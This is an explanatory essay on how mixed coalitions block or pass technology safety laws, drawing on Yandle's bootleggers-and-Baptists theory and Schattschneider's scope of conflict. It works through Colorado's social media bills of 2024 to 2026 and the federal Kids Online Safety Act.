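# Unexpected coalitions that block or pass technology safety laws

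## What a technology safety law is, and what makes a coalition unexpected

An unexpected coalition is a set of groups that normally oppose each other, or have nothing to do with each other, but push for the same result on a bill. In the United States, churches and trade unions have taken sides on bills about artificial intelligence, gun rights groups on bills about 3D printers, and civil liberties organisations on bills about children's use of social media. Few of these groups have much interest in the technology itself. But a legislator with no strong view on software may have a strong view on the gun lobby, and that can be enough to decide whether a bill passes. These coalitions matter more now that legislatures are deciding what to require of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Bills often define these models by the computation used in training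 or by the developer's revenue.

A technology safety law puts duties or limits on a product or service to reduce harm from it. One example is the federal limits on car exhaust that led American carmakers to fit catalytic converters in the 1970s. The limits worked less well than their supporters hoped. The economist Bruce Yandle complained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that drivers ruined the converters by filling up with cheaper leaded petrol. The limits still count as a technology safety law because the definition depends on a law's aim, not its result. The federal subsidy for corn ethanol does not count, because it handed out money and put no duty on anyone's product. Corn growers nonetheless defended it in 1998 by talking about global warming, as Yandle recounts in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

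An outside group takes part in the fight over a technology bill but neither makes nor sells the technology. The Teamsters, a union that includes many truck drivers, are an outside group on a bill about driverless trucks. NetChoice, a trade association, doesn't make or sell the technology either, but it represents large social media companies, so it counts as industry on a social media bill. An organisation's role can change from bill to bill. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, which represents gun makers, is industry on a bill about gun locks and an outside group on a bill about 3D printers. An outside group usually gets involved because of a triggering clause, a provision that affects the group's central interest, and it may not care about the rest of the bill.

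A mixed coalition is made up of groups that usually oppose each other, or that have unrelated aims, but work for the same outcome. A coalition can be large without being mixed. According to *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008), a campaign around 2000 for federal money to screen newborn babies' hearing had 29 major participants. They were medical associations, children's advocates and groups concerned with deafness, all of which one would expect to support it.

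### Coalitions, coincidences and front groups

Groups on the same side of a bill often aren't working together, though press reports tend to describe any odd line-up as an alliance. Members of an organised coalition coordinate by signing one letter, dividing up the legislators to visit and agreeing on what they will accept. Other groups merely oppose the same bill. They may never speak to each other, and their reasons may conflict, as when one group thinks the bill goes too far and another thinks it does too little. When Hojnacki and colleagues counted the "sides" in a policy dispute, they deliberately treated everyone who sought the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together.

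Treating groups that oppose a bill separately as a coalition is good enough for counting votes on a given day, but the difference matters once the bill's sponsor offers an amendment. An organised coalition can negotiate as a body and agree to changes on its members' behalf. With separate groups, the sponsor has to deal with each in turn, and a change that satisfies one may anger another.

Some industry campaigns pose as independent groups. In the 1990s the National Smokers Alliance presented itself as a grassroots movement of ordinary smokers, while the tobacco company Philip Morris supplied much of its money. To a legislator, letters from such a group look much like letters from a real membership group. It helps to know who paid for the campaign, whether the group existed before the bill did, and whether it already held the position it now defends. Industry money alone doesn't prove that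 a group is a front, since an independent group can accept a donation and keep a position it has held for years.

### Where a bill can die

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a bill. In Congress, the earliest is the committee. A newly introduced bill goes to the committee that covers its subject, and the chair decides whether the committee acts on it. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), so a group can block a bill by persuading the chair to do nothing, without any member having to vote. If the chair schedules a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments, a majority of the committee must then agree to send the bill on.

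The leaders of the majority party choose which bills come to the House floor. Most bills take a fast route that allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting, so slightly more than a third of those voting can defeat even a popular bill. If the leaders choose to spend more time on the bill, they can bring it back under a special rule, a set of terms written for that one bill, and a simple majority can then pass it.

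Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, which has no ordinary procedure by which a simple majority can end debate. The Senate does much of its work by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill and a single objection defeats the request. Senators often warn their party leader in advance that they would object, a practice known as a hold. Leaders don't have to honour a hold, but they usually do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017), because ignoring it could use up scarce floor time and provoke a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate or the threat of it to prevent a vote. The Senate can overcome this opposition through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion to limit debate, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 agree, no more than thirty further hours of consideration follow. Starting debate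 on the bill can require a separate cloture vote. A bill with wide but lukewarm support may therefore not be worth a week of the Senate's time.

The 2026 midterm elections have not removed this obstacle. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, four short of the 60 they need to end a filibuster, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* Mesa (2026) notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that 41 senators can block a bill the majority wants. Fifty-one senators could change the practice by setting a new precedent, but at least four members of the Democratic caucus publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster. The party can lose no more than five votes, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026).

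Both chambers must then pass identical text, which gives opponents another chance to block the bill while negotiators trade versions. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and it rarely does. Democrats will be 11 votes short of two-thirds in the Senate, and President Trump will hold the veto power until January 2029. So for the next two years, a federal technology safety law can pass only if the president doesn't veto it or many Republicans vote to override him.

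State legislatures follow a similar path with fewer obstacles. In California, a bill goes through committee and both chambers, then to the governor, who can veto it, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. California has no equivalent of the 60-vote rule.

A bill must get through every one of these stages to become law, but opponents need to stop it at only one. A federal bill faces six: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement on a common text, and the president's decision. If a bill had an 80 percent chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Real stages are not independent, since a bill that 90 senators support is unlikely to meet a veto, and committees rarely mark up a bill that they expect to reject. Blocking a bill is still easier than passing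 one, and defenders of existing policy won far more often than challengers in the 98 federal disputes that Hojnacki and colleagues followed.

The asymmetry also affects who can work together. The groups in a blocking coalition need to agree only that a bill should fail, while those in a passing coalition must agree on the details of a text and supply the votes to enact it.

Blocking a bill stops it only temporarily. A bill that has not become law lapses when the two-year Congress ends, as the current one does in January 2027, and its sponsors can reintroduce it as soon as the next one begins. Opponents therefore have to block the bill every time it returns, and if it passes once, the same veto points make the law hard to repeal.

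A few terms recur in these fights. A scored vote is one that a group announces it will count in its published rating of each legislator, which adds political risk to votes that most constituents would never hear about. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, so a weak federal law with a preemption clause can protect the public less than having no federal law. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. The word "reasonable" gives whoever enforces the law considerable discretion, which worries groups that distrust the enforcer.

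### Why unlikely allies turn up

In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed draft regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses grateful for the help, and was surprised that some businesses feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His explanation, known as "bootleggers and Baptists," takes its name from supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Regulators didn't object, because a closing law is easy to administer.

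By 1999 Yandle had turned the story into a general claim that social regulation lasts when both kinds of backer demand it. The Baptists give politicians a public reason to act and the bootleggers supply money, and neither is enough alone. Baptists care about the principle of the law while bootleggers care about its details, so a bootlegger who backs a ban on Sunday selling does not want a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's strongest modern example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not it burned dirty coal, to install scrubbers, costly equipment that cleans the exhaust. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did interests tied to the high-sulphur coal of the eastern states, which stood to lose customers if plants could comply by switching to cleaner western coal.

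Anyone who accepts this will look for a company or union that profits from a lasting technology safety law, and will check the law's detailed provisions before the speeches about it. Unions can count as bootleggers because Yandle thought that labour, like industry, wants protection from competition and technological change. The partners don't have to meet. In the story, the Baptists and bootleggers are allied only by coincidence and would probably not want to be seen working together.

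Yandle also wrote that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once someone has explained the theory, which is a reason for some caution. Nearly every rule makes money for somebody, so finding a beneficiary afterwards proves little unless the beneficiary lobbied for the rule or the text changed to suit it. The evidence for the theory is mostly well-chosen cases. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with years in government, reports that the pattern is universal in its author's experience and that the moral arguments that win can differ greatly from one administration to the next. A larger gap is that the theory concerns rules that pass, so it explains little about a group that blocks a bill on principle and earns nothing from doing so.

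The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), that if Harry intervenes in a conflict between Tom and Dick, the conflict changes no matter what Harry does. The number of people involved, which he called the scope of the conflict, therefore does much to decide the result. A side that knows it will win a small conflict has good reason to keep it small, while the losing side has reason to take it to the public authorities and involve more people. His book *The Semisovereign People* (1960) develops the argument using the example of a street fight and its onlookers. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, part of an archive of students' notes, quotes a line from the book stating that, as likely as not, "the audience determines the outcome of the fight."

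Delay helps the side that wants to draw more people into a conflict. Schattschneider observed that procedures which postpone decisions create occasions for agitation, so each veto point is a chance to recruit allies as well as a place to stop a bill. New participants also change what the conflict is about. He thought the greatest danger to any conflict was being displaced by a bigger one, often irrelevant to it, because people rank their quarrels and drop the lesser for the greater. This happens when a bill about printer software becomes a fight over gun ownership. The same ranking explains why old enemies join forces when each decides that the quarrel between them matters less than the current one.

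On this view, the losing side has the most reason to bring in new groups. Technology companies usually defend existing law and prefer to avoid public attention. Once a safety bill has the votes, however, the company is losing, and it gains by showing a church or a gun club the one clause likely to alarm them. Sponsors who are ahead should want a short bill and an early vote, and a bill that sits for two years is likely to gain opponents.

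Schattschneider said that a point of view like his cannot be proved, and it leaves many questions open. He had no rule for predicting which side a crowd will take. Large numbers of participants also don't always lead to conflict. The hearing-screening campaign had 29 participants and met no active opposition, while the national dispute over storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had only eight major players.

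The two accounts differ most over timing. In Yandle's account, the bootlegger wants the rule from the start and only has to keep quiet about why. In Schattschneider's, someone already in the fight has to bring in an outsider. Knowing when a group wrote its first letter and who first sent it the bill can help tell the two apart. Without that record, a list of supporters will often fit either account.

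## Colorado's social media bills: how one clause brings in a new opponent

Lobbyists in Colorado register the bills they work on, along with the client, the client's position and a start date. The register covers two child-safety bills, one from 2024 and one from 2025. Both had overwhelming support, and both failed after groups with little interest in children's use of social media opposed them. Abortion rights and natural medicine groups stopped the first. A gun rights group campaigned against the second over wording that had also been in the first, though no gun rights group had registered a position on the first bill.

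### What stopped the 2024 bill

Senate Bill 24-158 would have made social media companies verify every user's age, put minors' accounts on the most protective settings, and give parents tools to limit private messaging and endless scrolling. Nearly two dozen organisations supported it, among them a children's hospital, the state's police chiefs and Denver's school system. The Senate passed it 30 to 1 on 17 April 2024, but the bill failed two weeks later. The only senator to vote against it, the Republican Rod Pelton, thought Congress should handle the issue, according to Westword's *Social Media Bill Killed Amid Concerns From Abortion, Natural Medicine Advocates* (2024).

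The clauses that led to the defeat of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-158* (2024) had little to do with children. One required a platform that learned of a user of any age selling or advertising an "illicit substance" to investigate, and to remove the user within 24 hours of finding a violation. The bill exempted products made and sold under Colorado's licensing rules, but the exemption didn't mention personal use of psilocybin mushrooms and some other psychedelics, which Colorado voters had decriminalised in 2022. Advocates of these "natural medicines" feared that platforms would take down information about the drugs, and marched at the Capitol hours before the bill's House committee hearing on 1 May.

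The other clause required companies to keep data on users' identities and activities for at least a year, and to answer "any inquiry or legal process from a law enforcement agency" within thirty days. Police can make an inquiry without a warrant, and the bill didn't limit "law enforcement agency" to agencies in Colorado. Abortion rights groups feared that states where abortion is illegal would use the bill against people who travelled to Colorado for an abortion. They could point to Nebraska, where police in 2022 used a woman's Facebook messages as evidence that she had helped her teenage daughter end a pregnancy.

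Meghan Lukens, the bill's House sponsor, told the committee she could fix the drug problem by taking marijuana and natural medicines out of the definition, and by forbidding the sale of drugs but not their promotion. With a week of the session left, she had no such fix for the abortion problem. At her request, the committee voted 10 to 0 to postpone the bill to a date after the session ended, which is the usual polite way for Colorado legislators to kill a bill. The two clauses probably differed in what the sponsor would have had to give up. Hardly anyone supported the bill because of mushrooms, but district attorneys supported it because they wanted help catching drug and gun dealers who were using social media.

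The dates in the register fit Schattschneider's point that delay brings in opponents. FastDemocracy's *Social Media Protect Juveniles Disclosures Reports* (2024) lists cannabis businesses as seeking amendments from February, and the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) from March. Two abortion rights groups, Planned Parenthood of the Rocky Mountains and the Center for Reproductive Rights, registered on 15 April. Two Colorado groups, Cobalt and COLOR, registered on the day of the Senate's final vote, which would have been too late if the bill had needed only one chamber's approval. All four abortion rights groups registered to amend the bill, and none to oppose it.

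The lobbying register doesn't show who alerted the outside groups. One firm represented both Meta and the Healing Advocacy Fund, which promotes psychedelic therapy, and another represented both TikTok and Planned Parenthood. A warning could plausibly have come through these firms. But the second firm also represented Denver's schools, which supported the bill, so a shared lobbyist is weak evidence that one client recruited another.

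### What the sponsors repaired and what they left

Senate Bill 25-086, introduced in January 2025, had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor in each chamber. It dropped the age checks and the parental tools, which Lukens and a Republican colleague put in a separate bill. Its main remaining requirement was that companies remove users who sold drugs, sold guns illegally, or trafficked or sexually exploited minors. Companies would have had ten days to review a report and 24 hours to remove the user if the report proved true. They would also have had to comply with search warrants within 72 hours, run a hotline for the police and publish yearly figures on minors' use of their platforms.

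The sponsors had revised the clauses that sank the earlier bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-086* (2025) defined a "Colorado law enforcement agency" and tied "search warrant" to the state's own procedure. The exemption for natural medicine now covered products for personal use. The warrant provisions didn't apply to investigations of legal reproductive health care, according to Westword's *Colorado Bill Would Ban Drug, Gun Sales on Social Media* (2025). The changes worked, and Planned Parenthood and COLOR registered only to monitor the bill, while the Healing Advocacy Fund didn't register at all, according to the list reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Protections for Users of Social Media* (2025).

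The sponsors left the definition of "firearm" almost exactly as it had been. Besides ordinary guns and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun, it included "an unfinished or three-dimensionally printed frame or receiver of a firearm". The frame or receiver is the part that holds the firing mechanism. People can buy an unfinished one and complete it at home, or print one, to make a gun with no serial number, commonly called a ghost gun. The bill applied only to "the sale of a firearm in violation of state or federal law," so it didn't restrict making these guns and, read literally, affected no sale that was already legal.

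Gun rights campaigners thought the literal reading didn't matter. Rally for Our Rights' *SB25-086* (2025), a post on a Colorado gun rights site, argued that a social media company can't tell a lawful sale from an unlawful one, or a sale from a conversation about how to build a gun, and so would take down lawful posts to avoid penalties for leaving up too much. The post also called the bill "a gun control measure disguised as child protection," which is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, most of which is about other things. But Colorado Ceasefire, a gun control group, had made that claim somewhat more plausible by urging its supporters to back an "important gun violence prevention bill."

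The gun groups' strongest argument was about over-removal, and civil liberties groups shared much of it. Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado objected that a person who makes one unlawful post still has a right to speak on the platform. The two camps would disagree about nearly any bill on guns, but both objected to the duty to remove users.

### From passage to the veto

The Senate passed the bill on 26 February, and the House passed an amended version on 31 March, 46 to 18. On 4 April the Senate accepted the House's changes and passed the final version, 29 to 6. The bill reached Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had made his money in internet businesses, on 14 April. KSUT Public Radio (2025) reported that his office had testified against it in February and called it "fatally flawed."

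Colorado legislators can override a veto only while they are in session, and governors often act on bills after the session ends. This bill reached Polis early enough for an override, because he had ten days to decide and the session ran until 7 May.

Polis vetoed the bill on Thursday 24 April. His letter, quoted at length in Techdirt's *Colorado's Social Media Moral Panic Bill Dies After Governor's Thoughtful Veto* (2025), objected that the bill made private companies "judge and jury" over their users. The letter also gave an unusually wide range of people a reason to welcome the veto. Polis warned about the privacy of people searching for abortion or gender-affirming care and of immigrants whose posts might get them deported. He also listed sales pitches that platforms might remove out of caution: "wellness products, gunsmithing classes, or mental health supports for marginalized youth."

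On Friday the Senate overrode the veto, again by 29 to 6. Five Democrats and one Republican voted no, Coltrain reported in *Colorado Senate votes to override Gov. Jared Polis' veto*. Senator Lindsey Daugherty, a Democratic sponsor, wanted the House to vote the same day, but the House waited until Monday.

Over the weekend, Rocky Mountain Gun Owners sent texts and emails urging people to contact their legislators. The group claims more than 200,000 members, takes a "no-compromise" line on gun rights and regards the National Rifle Association as too moderate. In the texts, which went to registered Republicans, it warned that the bill would force companies into "mass surveillance of content posted on their platforms" in search of gun law violations, according to The Guardian's *They hoped their children's deaths would bring change* (2025). A person familiar with the state house described constant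 calls and emails, and activists yelling at legislators. Daugherty said that legislators, mostly Republicans, feared the group would back primary challengers against them.

House Republicans met on Monday morning, 28 April, for a discussion that one of their leaders called "spirited." That afternoon Representative Andy Boesenecker, the Democratic sponsor, told the House that there weren't enough votes to override the veto and asked it to postpone the vote until 9 May, two days after the session would end. The House agreed, 51 to 13.

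### The arithmetic

Colorado, like Congress, requires a two-thirds vote to override a veto, so the sponsors needed 44 of the House's 65 votes. They had won 46 in March, so they could lose no more than two.

A bill needs 33 votes to pass the House, so before the veto, opponents would have had to turn 14 of the bill's 46 supporters. Rocky Mountain Gun Owners registered against the bill on 1 March, a month before the House vote, but the bill still passed easily. After the veto, the group had to turn only three supporters to prevent an override.

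The override also needed Republican votes. Democrats held 43 seats, one short of the threshold, and eight of them hadn't voted for the bill. Eleven of the 46 yes votes on FastDemocracy's roll call came from Republicans. Unless more Democrats joined them, the sponsors needed nine of those eleven Republicans, who had the most to fear from an angry gun group.

This helps explain why the firearm definition had no effect in 2024. A triggering clause works only if someone in the group notices it and the group expects that acting will change the result. The 2024 bill died in committee before that could happen.

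### Why the House votes disappeared

The 51 to 13 vote to postpone is a poor guide to how many members had changed their minds. Both House sponsors voted to postpone, as did 30 others who had supported the bill in March. All 13 who voted against postponing were Democrats who had voted for the bill, as The Colorado Sun (2025) noted. Postponing spared members from voting against a child-safety bill they had recently supported. Because the House never took the vote that would have settled the matter, the explanations rest on what people said afterwards.

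Klamann and Coltrain reported in *Colorado lawmakers drop effort to override Gov. Polis' veto* that, according to Boesenecker, much of the lost support came from House Republicans amid the gun group's opposition. Two of them are known by name. Ty Winter, the assistant minority leader, had voted for the bill but said he would now have voted no. Rose Pugliese, the minority leader, announced that her support had eroded, according to Rally for Our Rights' *Colorado's Free Speech and Gun Rights Battle* (2025). A third Republican who had voted yes was absent from Monday's roll call, and an absence has the same effect as a no vote on a two-thirds threshold. That would have left 43 votes, though the absent member might have attended an actual override vote.

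Ten people involved with the bill told The Guardian that the gun group's campaign was instrumental in its defeat. Most of them had presumably worked to pass the bill, and blaming last-minute opposition is more comfortable than admitting they miscounted the votes. Daugherty doubted that the group, which had well-known money troubles, could have paid for the campaign itself, and Meta has since been accused of helping it. But who paid for the texts doesn't tell us whether they worked.

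The governor's influence is the main rival explanation. The Colorado legislature had not overridden a veto on anything but the budget in decades, and Boesenecker said that an override asks members to defy the governor as well as support a bill. TSS Colorado's *Gov. Polis stared down legislators that sought social-media regulation. Polis won* (2025) points out that he beat two other child-safety bills that spring. The sponsors of a bill on age checks for pornography sites withdrew it because of the veto threat, and Lukens's separate bill stalled; neither bill needed a gun group's opposition to fail. Without the veto, the social media bill would have become law with 46 votes. But the veto explains less about the change between Friday and Monday, because members had known for two months that Polis opposed the bill, and one known call from his office was to Matt Soper, a Republican who was already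 against it.

Daugherty said the votes were there on Friday and that House leaders wouldn't schedule the override because they knew it would succeed. Speaker Julie McCluskie denied delaying it on purpose and said the House already had a full day of floor work. Majority Leader Monica Duran said that even on Friday "it didn't have the votes" and that support had been soft at best. Both sides have an interest in their version. Boesenecker, who had less reason than Duran to protect the leadership, blamed the volume of bills for the delay and remembered Friday's counts as "all over the place." If he is right, nobody knew on Friday whether there were 44 votes, and the delay gave the gun group two days to make sure there weren't.

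Groups on the left had objected for much longer. ProgressNow Colorado, a liberal advocacy group, registered against the bill on 30 January, and the ACLU of Colorado moved from seeking amendments to opposition on 11 March. Thirty-five Democrats still voted for it on 31 March, so these objections alone can't explain a collapse four weeks later. Working Families Power, a sister organisation of the left-wing Working Families Party, registered only on Sunday 27 April. It could have persuaded some Democrats that weekend, though none has said so. These groups probably mattered more to the veto. Polis cited ProgressNow and the ACLU among the bill's opponents, alongside the libertarian-conservative Independence Institute, and opposition from the left made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that bereaved parents had helped to write.

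Polis's veto probably made it possible for a few defectors to defeat the bill, and the gun group probably supplied them. The margin was two votes, and the known defectors were Republicans. Duran may be right that the override would have failed on Friday, in which case the campaign only made the defeat certain. The register shows no sign that the gun group and the liberal groups coordinated, so they formed a blocking coalition only in the loosest sense.

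### The bills of 2026

Senator Lisa Frizell, a Republican sponsor of the vetoed bill, returned in 2026 with a much narrower one. Senate Bill 26-011 requires large platforms to staff a hotline for the police around the clock, acknowledge search warrants within eight hours and comply within 72. It doesn't require platforms to find or remove anyone, so the sponsors no longer had to define which drugs or gun parts would get a user banned. Polis signed it in March, and Frizell described the 2025 bill as overloaded, according to TSS Colorado's *Once-vetoed social-media regulatory bills are becoming law* (2026). The narrower bill left out the part that many of the parents had wanted most. One of them, whose son died after taking fentanyl that he had bought on Snapchat as a painkiller, had argued that the earlier bill might have got the dealer removed before the sale.

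House Bill 26-1255 tried to bring back some of what Frizell had left out. It followed the September 2025 shooting at Evergreen High School, whose perpetrator had posted warning signs on TikTok months before. The bill would have required platforms to report certain threatening users to the police. Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026 because he thought companies would report and remove lawful speech to avoid lawsuits, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026). The session had ended, so this time legislators could not attempt an override and opponents did not need an outside group to defeat one. Tammy Story, the bill's sponsor, plans to reintroduce it in 2027, when Colorado will have a new governor, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Gov. Polis vetoes first bills of the Colorado session* (2026).

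A third bill drew an opponent that neither earlier bill had. House Bill 26-1148 would have restricted the algorithms and notifications that keep minors online. It would also have required a minor's permission before any adult, including a parent, could see the minor's profile, activity, friends or location. The 2024 bill, by contrast, let parents view and manage a child's privacy settings. The Daily Citizen's *Deceptive Colorado Bill Hides Kids' Social Media Activity from Parents* (2026), from the conservative Christian organisation Focus on the Family, attacked the new bill over the permission clause but described the protections in the rest of the bill as similar to those in other child-safety bills.

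## The Kids Online Safety Act: opposite fears of the same power

Opponents of the federal Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) object to its central clause, whereas opponents of Colorado's bills objected to peripheral clauses on mushrooms, police inquiries and gun parts. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced KOSA in 2022. Its backers include most of the Senate and an organised movement of parents who blame social media for their children's deaths. Its critics include gay rights advocates and opponents of abortion, who make nearly the same argument against it.

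### The duty and who would enforce it

KOSA would put a duty of care on social media, online games, messaging apps and video services that minors commonly use. The version introduced in the Senate would require platforms to take reasonable care that "any design feature" they create or run doesn't cause or worsen certain harms to minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The harms include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, drug use, sexual exploitation, severe harassment and compulsive use of the platform. Depression and anxiety count only when the symptoms are clinically diagnosable and related to compulsive use. The Free Speech Coalition, which opposes the bill, includes this limit in its summary, *Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) 2025*.

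The rest of the bill is less contentious. Platforms would have to give minors the most protective settings by default, offer tools to parents and respond to users' reports of harm.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty of care by suing platforms, which could face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The original bill also let state attorneys general sue over the duty. The president appoints the FTC's five commissioners, and by law no more than three can belong to one party. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, leaving only Republicans.

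### Two fears and one argument

The argument against the duty has the same five steps whichever side makes it:

1. A platform breaks the law if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent the listed harms, and several of these are illnesses of the mind.
2. Congress can't list in advance everything that might make a teenager ill, so an official must decide what has caused harm and what care would have been reasonable.
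3. Some officials believe that speech they oppose on moral or political grounds also makes children ill.
4. A platform earns almost nothing from any one post and risks a large penalty for showing the wrong one, so it will remove whatever the official seems likely to object to.
5. Lawful speech therefore disappears, usually without a lawsuit in which a judge could protect it.

LGBTQ and civil liberties groups fear a Republican official who thinks that posts about being gay, changing gender or getting an abortion harm teenagers. House Republicans and anti-abortion groups fear a Democratic appointee who thinks that anti-abortion posts cause anxiety or depression in pregnant girls. Both sides expect the law to outlast the officials they trust, so they can agree that the FTC shouldn't have this power without agreeing about abortion or gender.

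LGBTQ groups have the better evidence for the third step. In 2022 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton issued an opinion that some medical treatments for transgender children were child abuse. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, wrote in 2023 that keeping "trans content" away from children protects them. In a video that circulated that year, Blackburn listed protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" among conservatives' priorities shortly before discussing KOSA. Her office said she was talking about two separate issues. In July 2025 the FTC itself held a workshop on the dangers of "gender-affirming care" for minors.

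Conservatives have less evidence for their fear, though it isn't baseless. In 2022 Democrats in Congress proposed a law directing the FTC to act against deceptive advertising by anti-abortion pregnancy centres. But that proposal was about misleading customers, and treating anti-abortion opinions as a danger to children's mental health would go a step further.

The fourth step has a precedent. After Congress made websites liable in 2018 for helping to promote prostitution, Craigslist closed its personal ads section in the United States, although most of the ads were lawful. Supporters of KOSA can fairly answer that the FTC would have to convince a court, and that no judge is likely to accept that a post about coming out causes an eating disorder. That argument works best for a company the size of Meta, which can afford to fight in court, but a small forum for gay teenagers might close before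 any judge heard the case.

### The 2022 letter and the 2024 rewrite

In November 2022, as the sponsors tried to pass KOSA before the end of the year, more than 90 groups sent Senate leaders a letter against it. The signatories included the ACLU, the LGBTQ media organisation GLAAD and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online. They warned that platforms would over-filter material about sex, gender and health to satisfy the bill's duty of care, and that its tools for parents would expose gay and transgender teenagers to hostile families. The bill lapsed with that Congress, and the sponsors reintroduced it in 2023.

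In February 2024, the bill's sponsors revised it so that the duty of care would apply to a platform's design features, such as infinite scrolling and notifications, and only the FTC could enforce that duty. State attorneys general could still enforce other parts of the bill. Several national LGBTQ groups, including GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for LGBTQ young people, then told the sponsors that they would not oppose the new draft. The number of senators sponsoring it rose above 60, enough to end a filibuster.

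The ACLU and the EFF continued to oppose the bill. The changes had reduced the number of officials who could misuse the duty, but one official would still decide what counted as harm. On this view, the groups that dropped their opposition were relying on the FTC not to misuse it. In February 2024 President Biden's appointees ran the agency, while the attorneys general the groups feared most were in Republican states. The change protected the groups much less a year later, after President Trump had taken office.

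### Does the duty cover design or content?

KOSA's sponsors reply to both sets of critics that the bill regulates how a product works, not what people say on it. For some features this is right. A regulator can measure whether autoplay keeps children awake without knowing what they watched. It can also ask why an app suggests adult strangers as friends to a 13-year-old. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that when the Senate Commerce Committee considered the bill in August 2026, its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, talked about young people in her state who had died from fentanyl in pills bought through dealers on Snapchat. A company could make it harder for dealers to contact children without judging anyone's opinions.

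The reply is much weaker for recommendations. The bill counts systems that use personal data to choose what a user sees next as design features. If a feed contributes to a girl's eating disorder, it usually does so by showing her one video after another about extreme dieting. To prove this, the FTC would have to show that those videos were harmful and that the platform should have recommended something else. An official could make the same claim about videos on gender transition or abortion.

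Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, asked the Senate in 2024 whether anyone would object to infinite scrolling through Shakespeare or algebra problems. He concluded that the bill's real target was content. That goes too far, because a child who can't stop scrolling at three in the morning loses sleep whatever is on the screen, and the bill lists compulsive use as a harm. But Paul's question does help separate rules about design from rules about content, since a rule is about design if the harm would remain after replacing every video with algebra.

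The bill has two safeguards against misuse. Platforms do not have to stop minors from deliberately searching for something, and in December 2024 the sponsors added a clause barring the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. The first does not help teenagers who don't yet know what to search for and may depend on recommendations. The second restrains the FTC but does not stop a cautious company from removing posts before the FTC acts.

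Courts wouldn't rely on the "design" label either. Some limits on design don't restrict speech, and judges ask only whether such a law has a rational basis, the Congressional Research Service explains. Design rules that restrict speech because of its content can face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. The Supreme Court has also recognised that a platform may be exercising its own speech rights when it decides what to display and in what order. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept part of a California law on hold, though its defenders had also presented it as a rule about design. The law required companies to assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful material, and the court objected that this left companies to decide what speech was harmful.

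The sponsors could make their reply true by limiting the duty to harms that pass Paul's test, or by excluding recommendations from it. But many parents support KOSA because of what platforms recommended to their children. As with the search warrant clause in Colorado, the sponsors would lose some of their most committed supporters if they removed the part that alarms opponents.

### Passage in the Senate and a stall in the House

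The Senate passed KOSA, combined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024. Two of the three opponents came from different parties but had similar objections. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, took seriously the fears of LGBTQ young people and worried about lawsuits against services that offer encryption. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, warned that the FTC could censor political and religious views it disliked. Rand Paul cast the third no vote.

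Three senators couldn't defeat the bill in a roll call vote, but one leader could block it in the House. Students for Life Action, an anti-abortion group, came out against the bill in the summer of 2024. A House committee approved a revised version that September, but the leadership never scheduled a floor vote. In December, Speaker Mike Johnson said that lawmakers had to be sure a duty of care wouldn't "open the door for violations of free speech," according to The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The viewpoint clause was largely an attempt to win over House Republicans, and it failed. The bill died when that Congress ended.

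Johnson made his objection after Trump had won the election, when Republicans were about to take control of the FTC. If House Republicans had feared only the Democrats then running the agency, the objection should have faded. One explanation is that they were thinking of later administrations, which would fit the argument about discretion. Another is that free speech was the easier reason to give in public, since a duty of care would also expose companies to many negligence lawsuits and technology companies were lobbying against it. Johnson's public statements fit both explanations. The votes and letters of 2026 are a better test, because the House removed the duty that year.

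Conservatives were never united on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Focus on the Family's news site, the Daily Citizen, made the case for it in *Child Safety Advocates Push Congress to Pass the Kids Online Safety Act*, published after the sponsors reintroduced the bill on 14 May 2025. Focus on the Family later criticised a Colorado bill for hiding children's accounts from their parents, whereas KOSA gives parents more control.

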